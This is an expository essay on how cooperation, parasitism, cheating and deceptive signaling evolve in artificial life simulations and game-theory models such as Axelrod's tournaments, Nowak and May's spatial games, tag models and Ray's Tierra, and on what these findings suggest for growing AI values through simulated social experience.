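# Emergent Social Behavior in Artificial Life Simulations, and What It Predicts for Growing AI Values

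## What an artificial life world is and how social behavior can arise in one

Artificial life is a research field that studies living systems by building things that behave like them. *Artificial life* (Bedau, 2003) divides the field into "soft", "hard" and "wet" branches, which work with software, robots and biochemicals respectively. An artificial life world belongs to the soft branch and is a computer simulation in which a population of agents acts, reproduces with variation and undergoes selection. The agents may be self-copying programs, simulated robots, or little more than strategies for a simple game. The programmer writes rules for single agents and their surroundings, but none for the population as a whole, then runs the simulation for many generations and watches what the population does. If the agents end up sharing or stealing food, that pattern is "emergent" only in the sense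 that it came out of many local interactions.

The field got its name at a workshop that the computer scientist Christopher Langton organized at Los Alamos National Laboratory, New Mexico, in September 1987. Langton's newsgroup posting *Re: Non-carbon based life* (1987) announced that the biologist Richard Dawkins and the computer scientist John Holland would attend, and offered $100 for the most lifelike system on show. The topics included a general theory of life that would not depend on any particular material. In *Artificial Life* (1993), Langton argued that biologists cannot tell which features any life must have and which are accidents of one history, because they have only studied life on Earth, all of it descended from common ancestors. Since alien life is unlikely to become available for comparison, he concluded that we have to build other examples. The ecologist Tom Ray made the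 same argument in *Synthetic Life* (1993). He complained that biology has a "sample size of one" and presented Tierra, his world of self-copying programs, as a second instance of life.

The more a builder decides the outcome in advance, the less a second example can teach. *The View from Elsewhere*, by Wheeler, Bullock and colleagues, records disagreement about this at a 2001 workshop. Bedau argued that verbal theories often sound plausible until someone tries to make them concrete enough to simulate, though he granted that general principles of life may not exist. Anil Seth passed on a worry from ecology that a model with many adjustable settings may produce whatever result its builder wanted.

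### The evolutionary loop

In a small invented world, a hundred grazers live on a grid of squares where grass grows. Each grazer has one inherited number, its sharing rate, which is the fraction of every mouthful it gives to whoever stands next to it. The rates start out random. A grazer dies when it runs out of energy, and produces an offspring in a neighboring square when it has stored ten units. The offspring inherits its parent's sharing rate, plus or minus a small random amount.

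These rules are enough for evolution to occur. The grazers differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and the sharing rate affects how soon a grazer reaches ten units (selection). Suppose one grazer gives away 30% of its food, its neighbor gives away nothing, and both find the same amount of grass. The neighbor reaches ten units first and leaves more offspring, most of which also share little or nothing. After a few hundred generations, sharing should almost disappear.

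However, offspring appear beside their parents, so a generous grazer's neighbor is often its own child or sibling, with nearly the same sharing rate. Much of the food it gives away therefore helps produce more generous grazers. Whether sharing spreads or dies out depends on how strong this effect is, and can be worked out using Hamilton's rule, described below.

In practice many researchers run the loop as a genetic algorithm, which Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, set out in four steps:

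1. Generate a random population.
2. Calculate the fitness of each member.
3. Build a new population from the fitter members, with mutation and with crossover, which mixes parts of two parents.
4. Go back to step 2.

### Built-in and endogenous fitness

Step 2 involves a major choice about how to determine fitness. In most engineering uses, the experimenter writes a formula for it. In Bedau's example, a search for the shortest route between two cities, a route's fitness is one divided by its length. This is built-in fitness, a score chosen by the experimenter that determines who reproduces. To use built-in fitness in the grazer world, the experimenter would stop the simulation after 500 time steps, count the grass each grazer had eaten and copy the half that had eaten the most.

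The grazer world as first described has no such score. A grazer reproduces if it gathers enough energy before it dies, and fitness that arises this way is called endogenous. Mitchell and Forrest illustrate it with a world by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which agents move about a grid among food, predators and hiding places. Each agent inherits two small neural networks. One rates how good the agent's situation is and stays fixed for life. The other chooses the agent's moves and learns during life to bring about situations that the first rates highly. The rating network therefore works as a set of inherited goals, which Ackley and Littman did not choose.

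Early in a run, the genes for rating nearness to food stayed almost the same across the population, since agents needed that rating to learn to approach food. Later those genes varied more, while the genes for the agents' starting behavior became more uniform. Ackley and Littman proposed that agents by then approached food from birth, so it mattered less whether they also rated it as good. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analyzed the effect or measured its strength.

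Even when fitness is endogenous, the designer still decides what reproduction requires, what kills an agent and where its offspring land. In the grazer world, the seemingly minor decision to put offspring next to their parents may determine whether sharing survives.

### Selection between individuals and between groups

If the experimenter fences the grazers into ten pastures of ten, there are two ways to breed the next generation. One is to breed from the best-fed grazers, wherever they live. The other is to find the pasture whose grazers ate the most in total and restock all ten pastures with their offspring. This choice sets the level of selection, which is whether individuals or whole groups found the next generation. Under group selection, sharing can spread if it raises the pasture's total, even when every sharer eats less than the grazers in the same pasture that don't share.

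In a simulation, the programmer can set whether selection acts on groups, but biologists have argued for decades about whether it does so in nature. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) distinguishes an old version of group selection from a newer one. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals hold back from breeding because groups that overuse their food die out. Later theory showed that this works only under very restrictive conditions. In John Maynard Smith's 1976 model, it fails once more than one migrant per group succeeds in breeding elsewhere. Field studies also found that animals bred at the rate that maximized their own lifetime success. The newer version, from the 1970s, concerns small groups of individuals that interact for part of their lives, and cooperation can evolve in these groups.

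Biologists can also describe much of the same evolution in terms of relatedness between individuals. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, treats the group and relatedness descriptions as rival ways of organizing explanations, and points out that the group description, at least in one standard form, applies only to populations made up of distinct groups. The fenced pastures are divided into such groups by design, unlike the open grid.

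### Names for social behaviors

Biologists define social behaviors by their effects on reproduction. West and colleagues call a behavior social if it changes the reproductive success of both the individual that performs it (the actor) and another individual (the recipient). Mutual benefit raises both individuals' success, selfishness raises the actor's and lowers the recipient's, altruism lowers the actor's and raises the recipient's, and spite lowers both. These effects are measured over a whole lifetime, so a favor that sets the actor back today but benefits it more next month is not altruism. For this reason, West and colleagues do not classify reciprocity (helping that depends on how the partner has behaved before) as altruism.

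Cooperation is a broader term than altruism. It covers any behavior that benefits another individual and that selection favors at least partly because of that benefit. The second condition excludes accidental benefits. For example, elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants do not produce it for that reason, so West and colleagues do not count it as cooperation.

Much confusion about altruism comes from comparing the actor's outcome with the wrong baseline. Suppose two grazers share a pasture, and one uses 1 unit of energy to grow 3 units of grass, which they split evenly. The grower gains half a unit overall and its partner gains one and a half, so the grower does worse than its partner but better than if it had done nothing. Some writers on group selection call such behavior "weakly altruistic". West and colleagues rightly classify it as mutual benefit, because a gene's spread depends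 on how its carriers do relative to the whole breeding population, of which the partner is only a small part.

Less friendly behaviors are defined in the same way. A cheater takes the benefits of a cooperative system without contributing to it. A parasite reproduces by using the resources or code of another organism, its host, and harms the host in the process. The definition of deception depends on that of a signal. West and colleagues use Maynard Smith and David Harper's definition of a signal as an act or structure that changes the behavior of others, evolved because of this effect, and works because the receivers' response also evolved. A deceptive signal misleads receivers to the sender's advantage. For example, grazers might evolve to call when they find grass and to come when they hear a call. A mutant that called from bare ground, and so drew rivals away from its own patch, would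 then be sending a deceptive signal.

None of these words implies intention. Ray wrote of programs that "deceive" one another, but those programs descend from an ancestor only 80 instructions long. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, observed altruism in simulated robots that inherited only 33 numbers. Seth Bullock, in *The View from Elsewhere*, warned that some audiences project extra reality onto simple simulations and mistake a surface likeness to animals for the point of the model. A finding that altruism evolved describes which agents left how many offspring. It does not establish what mechanism produced the behavior or whether anything like a motive was involved.

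### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the most widely studied model of why cooperation is hard to sustain. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs to the first player are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

An agent scores more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get only 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

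In an evolutionary version, the points stand for offspring. Suppose a fraction *p* of the population cooperates, and each agent meets a random partner once. A cooperator earns 3*p* on average, and a defector earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. The defector's lead is *p* + 1, which is positive at every value of *p*, so cooperators decline from any starting point. Average earnings fall from 3 towards 1 as they do.

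Cooperating can be the better choice when the game is repeated. Suppose the player meets the same partner again after each round with probability *w*, and the partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. By defecting now, the player scores 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2, but then scores 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Cooperating therefore gives a higher expected total if the player can expect more than one further round, which is the case when *w* is greater than one half.

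Reciprocity still has two weaknesses. First, if the number of rounds is fixed, a strategy that defects only in the last round does better than one that never defects, a strategy that defects in the last two does better still against that one, and so on until no one cooperates in any round. Second, reciprocity can sustain cooperation once it is common, but a lone conditional cooperator cannot start it. A population of pure defectors is stable even when *w* is high, because the lone cooperator earns 0 in its first round and 1 in each round after that, while the defectors earn 1 in every round with each other.

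### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton found another route in 1964, one that needs no repeated meetings and no memory. Hamilton's rule is that costly helping spreads when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both in offspring, and *r* is the relatedness between them. If a grazer gives up one offspring so that its neighbor can have three more, the behavior spreads when *r* is above one third. Worker ants are the classic case. As *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* explains, a gene that leads a worker to give up breeding can still spread if the worker helps relatives enough, because those relatives carry the same gene more often than chance would predict.

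"More often than chance" is the important part. Relatedness measures how much more alike two interacting agents are genetically than two drawn at random. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a formula:

*r* = (*Q* − *Q̄*) / (1 − *Q̄*)

Here *Q* is the probability that actor and recipient carry identical copies of the gene, and *Q̄* is the same probability for two random members of the population. So *r* is 1 between clones in a mixed population and 0 between random partners, however similar the population is.

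A simulation's designer can set relatedness directly. Waibel and colleagues put their robots in groups of eight. Eight unrelated genomes gave *r* = 0, and eight copies of one genome gave *r* = 1. Seven copies of one genome plus a single copy of another gave about 0.75. This is the average over all eight robots, since each of the seven has clones for six of its seven groupmates and the odd one out has none. When the designer doesn't set relatedness, it has to arise within the simulation. Birch lists kin recognition, limited dispersal and a shared preference for the same habitat among the possible causes. The grazers' relatedness comes from limited dispersal, but relatives crowded together also compete for the same grass, which reduces the benefit of helping.

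The rule is simplest to apply when *b* and *c* are constant, but in the prisoner's dilemma they vary. An agent that cooperates scores 2 points less than if it had defected when its partner cooperates (3 instead of 5), but only 1 point less when its partner defects (0 instead of 1). Suppose each agent meets its own type with probability *r* and a random partner otherwise. Rare cooperators can then spread if *r* is above one third, but common cooperators can prevent defectors from spreading only if *r* is above one half.

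Researchers also dispute what the rule explains. Birch notes that its most general form is close to a tautology, like saying that a candidate wins a US presidential election exactly when that candidate wins more than 269 electoral votes, which is true but doesn't help forecast the winner. A researcher who computes *r*, *b* and *c* from the full record of who reproduced already knows the result. Birch still defends the general form as a way to sort explanations, since any account of how selection spread a behavior that reduces the actor's own reproduction must name some source of relatedness. Prediction requires a version with stronger assumptions. An artificial life world is well suited to testing such a version because the experimenter can fix all three quantities before the run starts, as Waibel and colleagues did with their robots.

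A developmental approach to AI values proposes to produce an AI's values through growth and social experience, often in simulated worlds, instead of specifying them or training them in directly. Artificial life researchers have let social behavior develop among simulated agents since the 1980s, and their simulations have produced parasites and cheaters as well as helpers. Anyone who hopes to grow good values this way needs to know which conditions led to helpers and which led to parasites and cheaters.

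## Game models: when cooperation spreads and when it collapses

In the simplest artificial life worlds, an agent is only a strategy for playing a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. It has a score, but no body and nothing to eat. Because researchers set every payoff, they can use these models to establish quite precisely which conditions are enough for cooperation to spread and what makes it collapse.

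### Axelrod's tournaments

The most famous result came from a contest that involved no evolution. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and one that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Tit for Tat, written by Anatol Rapoport, won among the 14 entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs, which Tit for Tat also won. This time entrants did not know how long a match would last, so they could not write programs to defect in the final round.

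Tit for Tat can never outscore its partner within a match, because it defects only after the partner has. It won overall because both sides tended to score well in its matches. Axelrod attributed this to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it doesn't try to beat its partner, and it is simple enough for others to understand.

For a long time nobody could rerun either tournament, because the code of the first is lost and only a file of the submitted strategies, written in the programming language Fortran, survives from the second. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got this code to run on modern computers with minimal changes. They repeated the tournament 25,000 times because some of the programs make random choices. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto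 Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31%, so it might well have won in 1980 with different random numbers. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of a run of mutual retaliation, and every 25 turns it checks whether its opponent looks random or mostly hostile.

Most other entries moved by no more than three places. The main exception near the top was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. Its surviving code contains a counter that can carry over from one match to the next, but Knight and colleagues could not tell whether this bug had affected the original results.

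They then added later strategies to the field. With one to four additions, in every possible combination from a pool of 209, Tit for Tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. When all 209 joined the original 63, however, the best original entry, Borufsen's, finished 16th. Most of the programs ranked above it had been trained automatically. In a blog post about the work, Knight (2025) argued that the original field, in which players cooperated 75% of the time, was unusually well suited to Tit for Tat, and he called generalising from that tournament "a mistake."

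*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports the broadest test so far, with 45,600 tournaments. In each of 11,400 trials, a random group from a library of 195 strategies played four tournaments: an ordinary one, one with noise (a chance that a player's move flips), one in which any round could be the last, and one with both noise and an uncertain ending. No strategy did well in all four formats.

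Two of Axelrod's recommendations held up poorly. Complicated strategies often won, and so did strategies that were "a little bit envious". The trained strategies among them seem to have cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Their success in ordinary tournaments is not very surprising, since their developers had trained them against many of the same opponents. More generally, winners tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their tournament. Tit for Tat does this by copying its opponents, which may explain its early success.

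A strategy's rank therefore depends heavily on who else is playing. In an evolving population, the mix of strategies changes from one generation to the next, and a strategy that spreads changes the conditions that allowed it to spread.

### Lindgren's evolving strategies

In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) let strategies evolve. Each strategy was a table that listed a move for each of the 64 possible histories of the last three rounds (four outcomes per round), plus six entries for the opening moves. Populations of 20 evolved for 50 to 150 generations. Strategies resembling Tit for Tat became common, but cooperation sometimes collapsed and recovered.

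The physicist Kristian Lindgren published a model in 1991 in which memory could grow as well. Arthur, in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, singles out two additions as important: players sometimes make mistakes, and mutations can give a strategy a deeper memory. The model works as follows:

1. Each strategy is a table of moves. The shortest tables have two entries, one for the partner's last move being a defection and one for its being a cooperation. There are four such tables: always defect, always cooperate, Tit for Tat, and its opposite.
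2. In every generation, each strategy plays all the others. Strategies that score well make more copies of themselves and those that score badly die out, while the total number of players stays the same.
3. Now and then a player makes the opposite move from the one in its table.
4. A mutation can flip one entry. It can also double the table by attaching a copy of the table to itself, or cut the table in half.

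Doubling the table doesn't immediately change behavior. Tit for Tat's two entries become four, one pair for when the player itself last cooperated and one for when it last defected, but the two pairs prescribe the same moves. The extra memory affects behavior only if a later mutation changes one half of the table.

Selection favors using that memory when players make mistakes. Suppose two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake, which may leave both defecting. Over a long match, the four possible outcomes become equally common. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player averages 2.25 points per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

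A player that also remembers its own last move can do better. The strategy "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, score 1, and switch back to cooperating. But against a player that always defects, win-stay, lose-shift keeps switching between cooperation and defection, so the defector alternates between scoring 5 and 1, for an average of 3. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also average 3 with each other if they make no mistakes, but mistakes lower their average slightly, so defectors can invade.

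Still longer memories can close this gap. Some of Lindgren's runs produced strategies that remember both players' last two moves and, after a mistake, defect together twice before they cooperate again. A constant defector can exploit them only once every three rounds, and averages about 2.3 points per round.

In Lindgren's runs, a few strategies would coexist for a long time with little change, until a mutant that could exploit one of the common strategies spread. Many strategies then died out within a short period, and a new mixture took over, often with longer memories. Biologists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Shannon (1998), in *Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games*, found it across a wide range of settings but not in control runs without adaptation, so random drift alone does not seem to produce it.

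### Why no strategy is safe

In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) argue that better strategies would not prevent cooperation from collapsing. They attribute the collapses to indirect invasion, in which a harmless mutant strategy spreads by chance and allows a second strategy to invade that could not have done so by itself.

In a population where everyone plays Tit for Tat and nobody makes mistakes, a mutant that always cooperates behaves exactly like everyone else, since there are no defections to punish. It has no advantage or disadvantage, so its numbers drift up and down at random. An observer could not tell a population of retaliators from one of unconditional cooperators until a defector arrived.

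Suppose a fraction *q* of the population now cooperates unconditionally, and the game continues after each round with probability *w*. Everyone scores 3 per round. A lone defector gets 5 per round from the unconditional cooperators. From Tit for Tat players it gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, which works out at 5 − 4*w* per round. Its overall average is

5*q* + (5 − 4*w*)(1 − *q*)

which is greater than 3 when *q* is greater than 1 − 1/(2*w*). If *w* is 0.9, defectors can invade once 44% of the population has stopped retaliating. Longer games raise this threshold, but never above one half.

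The way back to cooperation is also indirect. In a population that always defects, a "suspicious" version of Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies, behaves like everyone else and can become more common by chance. Once it is common, a mutant that cooperates in its first two rounds and then copies can spread. The suspicious player copies the mutant's first move, so both cooperate from the second round on. Ordinary Tit for Tat would fail because it would answer the suspicious player's opening defection with its own, and the two would then take turns defecting.

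A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by being the only one to abandon it. In earlier work, García and van Veelen proved that when the game is likely enough to continue, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however elaborate the strategy, has an indirect path out of it. In their simulations, which set no upper limit on the complexity of strategies, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed in populations of 512 and 1,024. García and van Veelen conclude that the amount of cooperation depends more on the supply of mutants than on the agents' sophistication.

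The proof shows that cooperation can always break down, but not how long that takes, and a population might cooperate most of the time. It also relies on mutants that are exactly neutral. In a noisy game, a retaliator responds to accidental defections and an unconditional cooperator does not, so their scores differ and the drift between them is no longer neutral. However, cooperation still collapsed in Lindgren's populations, which did have noise.

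### Cooperation between neighbors

Reciprocity requires memory and repeated meetings. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperation can survive without either if agents stay in one place. In their model, every square of a grid holds an agent that either always cooperates or always defects. Each agent plays its eight neighbors and adds up its points. All agents then update at once, each adopting the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbors.

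The textbook chapter *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) uses simple payoffs to work through the consequences. Two cooperators get 1 point each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets *b* points, where *b* is greater than 1, and the cooperator gets nothing. Two defectors get almost nothing.

A lone defector among cooperators scores 8*b*. Its neighbors score 7, since each of them has one bad neighbor, and the agents beyond them score 8. The defector has the highest score, so all eight neighbors become defectors. The defectors in this new block of nine have fewer cooperators to exploit, so the one in the middle scores 0, those on the sides score 3*b* and those at the corners score 5*b*. The corner defectors can convert the cooperators around them only if 5*b* is more than 8, so the block keeps growing only if *b* is above 8/5.

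A lone cooperator among defectors scores nothing and disappears at once. In a square block of nine cooperators, the one in the middle of each side has five cooperating neighbors and scores 5, while the defector facing it scores 3*b*. The block can therefore grow outward along its sides if *b* is below 5/3.

Both kinds of block can grow between 8/5 and 5/3. Cooperators gain ground along straight edges and lose it at corners, and the pattern can keep changing for a very long time. The share of cooperators settles at about 30% from most starting arrangements. Cooperators dominate the grid below 8/5, and defectors dominate above 5/3, where some clusters of cooperators can still survive.

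Because agents copy their neighbors, cooperators mostly end up next to other cooperators, as they did when the grazers had limited dispersal. But the payoffs in this version are mild: an exploited cooperator gets barely less than a defector facing another defector. By the same arithmetic, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a block of nine cooperators would survive among defectors without growing, and a lone defector among cooperators would start a growing block of defectors.

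If agents update one at a time in random order, the boundaries between clusters become ragged, which favors defectors. Nowak reports that cooperators can still invade under this rule, at least for *b* = 1.59, and that the two types usually coexist for an extremely long time. Lindgren, in *Evolutionary Dynamics in Game-Theoretic Models*, found that populations spread out in space usually avoided universal defection even in a game with a fixed number of rounds, where it is the only equilibrium.

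Simulations on the site EvoLudo show that spatial structure promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but inhibits it in the Snowdrift game. In that game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. A cooperator surrounded by defectors is therefore still better off cooperating, so it has less need for a cluster of cooperators to protect it.

### Helping those who look alike

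Agents that mix freely could get a similar benefit if they could recognize their own kind. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, tested this with arbitrary markers, or tags. Each agent inherits two numbers. One is its tag, between 0 and 1, which others can see. The other is its tolerance, which cannot fall below 0. When agent A meets agent B, it donates if the difference between their tags is no larger than A's tolerance:

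|*t*_A − *t*_B| ≤ *T*_A

A donation lowers the giver's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. In each generation, each of the 100 agents gets three chances to donate to a randomly chosen agent. Each agent then compares its score with another random agent's, and the higher scorer produces the offspring. Each offspring has a 10% chance of receiving a new tag and a 10% chance of a small change in tolerance. Pairs rarely meet again and agents have no memory, so they cannot reciprocate.

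Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents took 73.6% of their opportunities to donate. At first, selection favored intolerant agents, because they received donations from tolerant ones and gave few themselves. In a typical run, the donation rate fell from about 67% to 43% within 70 generations. By then, some small groups of agents with nearly identical tags had formed. Their members donated to one another and multiplied, until one group made up 75–80% of the population.

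These clusters did not last. Nearly everyone a member met had a similar tag, so tolerance hardly affected its score. Because tolerance was already near its minimum, mutations tended to raise the average. Eventually a mutant appeared with a slightly different tag and a very low tolerance, and it received donations from the cluster's members without donating to them. Its descendants shared its tag, helped one another, and replaced the old cluster. Tolerance then began to rise again. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* (2003), which solves a simplified version mathematically, also attributes the cycle to random changes that raise tolerance more often than they lower it.

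The result depends on the number of chances to donate and the cost of donating. With one or two chances per generation instead of three, the donation rate was below 5%. With three, it stayed near 74% as the cost rose to 0.3, but dropped to 25% at 0.5 and 2% at 0.6.

The donation rule has a more serious problem. The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt pointed out in 2002 that an agent with a tolerance of 0 still donates to any agent with an identical tag. Since offspring usually inherit their parent's tag exactly, the model forces close relatives to help one another, and no mutation can produce an agent that always refuses. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed agents to refuse partners with identical tags, cooperation collapsed.

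In a cluster where everyone donates, an agent receives about three gifts per generation and makes three, for a score of 3 × 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.7. A mutant that had the same tag but never donated would average 3. Its descendants would inherit the tag, so the tag would no longer indicate who is generous. Hamilton's rule depends on whether partners are alike in helping, and they would now be alike only in their tags.

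The objection seems decisive against the broad claim that arbitrary tags are enough for cooperation. Axelrod (2005) himself later described the result as assuming a bias in favor of similar others, and reported that tags alone may not sustain widespread cooperation without such a bias already in place. The original model does establish the narrower claim that if agents cannot avoid helping their own kind, an arbitrary and changeable marker is enough to sort them into kinds.

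### How the agents produce their behavior

Roberts and Sherratt could find the weak point because a game model spells out all its rules, so a critic can change one and run the model again. Such a model can show that a particular set of payoffs, possible strategies and way of reproducing is enough for cooperation to spread. Cooperation in another population may still have arisen differently, because retaliation, clustering and forced generosity toward relatives can all produce similar amounts of helping.

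Game models also assume that agents can carry out their strategies. In the surviving Fortran code, Tit for Tat is essentially one instruction that sets the next move equal to the partner's last one. The tournament software supplies that move, already labeled as cooperation or defection, and keeps each partner's record separate. An agent with sensors and a body would have to tell its partners apart, notice that one of them had helped, remember it, and make its own help depend on the memory. Each of these abilities is of little use for reciprocity without the others, which may partly explain why reciprocity failed to evolve in an experiment with robots. Language models that play donation games with one another, by contrast, have already learned a great deal of social behavior from human writing.

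## Free-running worlds of self-copying programs: parasites, defenses and cheaters

In a game model, the researcher decides in advance which moves count as cooperation and defection. Tom Ray's Tierra has no such moves. Its digital organisms are programs that can only run simple machine instructions, and they copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Ray did not score their fitness, which depended only on how well they survived and copied themselves. Parasitism and cheating both evolved, though he wrote no code for either.

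*Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* (2021), a review, traces worlds of self-copying programs back to Core War, a 1984 game in which people write programs that fight for control of a computer's memory. Rasmussen and colleagues later added copying errors to a version of the game so that its programs could evolve. But the errors usually broke the programs, and the populations often died out.

### How Tierra works

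Ray (1991) tried to solve this problem in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* with a machine language in which programs would often survive a mutation. Core War instructions contain numbers, such as memory addresses, so about 10¹¹ different instructions are possible. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number.

A program jumps by matching patterns, which Ray called templates, because it has no numbers with which to specify an address. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when run and serve as the digits 0 and 1 in these patterns. If a jump instruction is followed by 0001, the computer searches for the nearest 1110, the opposite pattern, and continues from there. Ray took the idea from protein molecules, which interact when their shapes are complementary.

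Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions. An organism can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block that it requests for its offspring, but it can read and run any other organism's code. Its search for a template continues beyond its own block, usually for up to 200–400 instructions.

Each organism has its own simulated processor, and a routine called the slicer gives the processors short turns. If all turns are equally long, small organisms have an advantage because they have fewer instructions to copy. Ray could remove this advantage by making the length of a turn proportional to the organism's size. When memory is 80% full, another routine, the reaper, starts deleting organisms from the front of a queue. New organisms join at the back and move forward faster if they make errors, so the reaper mostly deletes old and faulty programs. Tierra also flips a random bit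 in memory about once per 10,000 executed instructions, and flips bits more often during copying.

Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which he had originally written to debug the simulator. It works as follows:

1. It finds the templates that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its size.
2. It requests a block of memory of that size.
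3. It calls its copy procedure, a section of code that copies the whole program into the new block, one instruction at a time.
4. It divides. The copy gets its own processor, and the parent goes back to step 2.

The first copy takes 839 executed instructions. After about 400,000, some 375 organisms fill the memory and the reaper starts work.

### From parasites to cheaters

The first parasite that Ray described needed only one flipped bit. In the ancestor, the template 1100 marks the start of the copy procedure, and 1110 marks the end of the organism. Flipping the third digit of 1100 turns it into 1110. An organism with this mutation finds the end marker in the middle of its code, so it calculates its size as 45 instead of 80 and copies only its first 45 instructions.

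The resulting offspring is a parasite. It can measure itself and request memory, but it cannot reproduce alone because it has no copy procedure. When it calls one, the search for the template continues into neighboring code. If an 80-instruction organism is nearby, the parasite's processor runs that organism's copy procedure and then returns to the parasite's own code.

The host loses no processor time, because the parasite runs the borrowed code on its own processor. The host is worse off only because it competes for space with a smaller program that copies itself faster. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* compares these parasites to brood parasites such as cuckoos. A parasite that finds no host within range makes errors and soon reaches the front of the reaper's queue. In soups with only these two types, parasites therefore became rare whenever hosts did, the hosts recovered, and the cycle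 repeated.

Some organisms of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed the 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas it coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Populations of 79-instruction organisms sometimes dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Eventually a 51-instruction parasite overcame the resistance. It was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same size against the resistant hosts, and none could invade.

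Hyper-parasites, which exploit parasites, evolved next, and the parasites went extinct. One hyper-parasite has 80 instructions and differs from the ancestor at 19 of them, but two changes matter most. After copying, it jumps straight back to its own reproduction code instead of returning to whichever program called the copy procedure. It also measures itself again after every copy. A parasite that borrows this copy procedure permanently loses control of its processor, which loads the hyper-parasite's location and size and makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on.

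Hyper-parasites of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only in groups. To measure itself again, such an organism needs to return to the beginning of its code, but it jumps to a template at the end. This works only if a similar organism sits just before it in memory. The jump then lands on the template at the end of that neighbor, and execution runs off the neighbor's end into the beginning of the original organism.

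Ray called these organisms social. They were invaded by cheaters 27 instructions long. A cheater sits between two social organisms and intercepts execution as it passes from one to the other. It loads its own location and size into the social organism's processor before execution continues, so the processor copies the cheater.

Ray attributed the social stage partly to high relatedness, since the population was genetically uniform after the hyper-parasites wiped out the parasites. This explanation doesn't fit Hamilton's rule very well, because neighbors in a uniform population are no more closely related than random partners. Helping also seems to take nothing from the neighbor, which only has to have the right template at its end. Ray's more convincing explanation is that relying on neighbors let the organisms use shorter templates, which helped make them 24% smaller than the ancestor. Uniformity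 would still have mattered, because almost any neighbor had the right template.

### What Ray's rules contributed

Ray emphasized that he had not programmed any of these interactions and that the organisms had in effect invented their own fitness functions. But he also wrote that the operating system and instruction set determine which interactions are possible. The parasite could exist only because Ray let organisms read and run each other's code but not write over it. If he had blocked all access, the parasite's calls to a copy procedure would have failed. With no protection at all, organisms could have overwritten each other, as programs do in Core War. The same access to other organisms' code allowed hyper-parasites to capture processors and cheaters to intercept execution.

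Selection for small size gave the parasite its advantage over its host and probably favored the social organisms' shorter templates. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reported studying the ecology in detail only in communities under this selection. When he made the slicer neutral to size, organisms stayed 80 to 90 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then abruptly gave way to organisms of about 400 to 800. In another run, the slicer gave each organism turns in proportion to the memory it occupied. One organism that evolved there had 36 instructions but requested space for 72, and so got twice the processor time.

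The sequence from parasites to cheaters took about a billion executed instructions. It shows that all these forms can evolve without being designed in, from a program that only copies itself and under rules that don't mention them. Ray could read every program, so he could show exactly how most of the forms worked.

It is much harder to tell from such a run how often something happens. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, so they were common under Ray's settings. For the later stages, he described particular organisms but did not count how many runs produced them. It is just as hard to interpret the fact that something never appeared. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* reports that Tierra never produced mutualism between different species by itself. Yet when Ray built two organisms by hand, each with only part of the ancestor's code, they could reproduce together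 and formed a stable partnership. So his rules allowed mutualism, but it did not evolve in the runs he watched.

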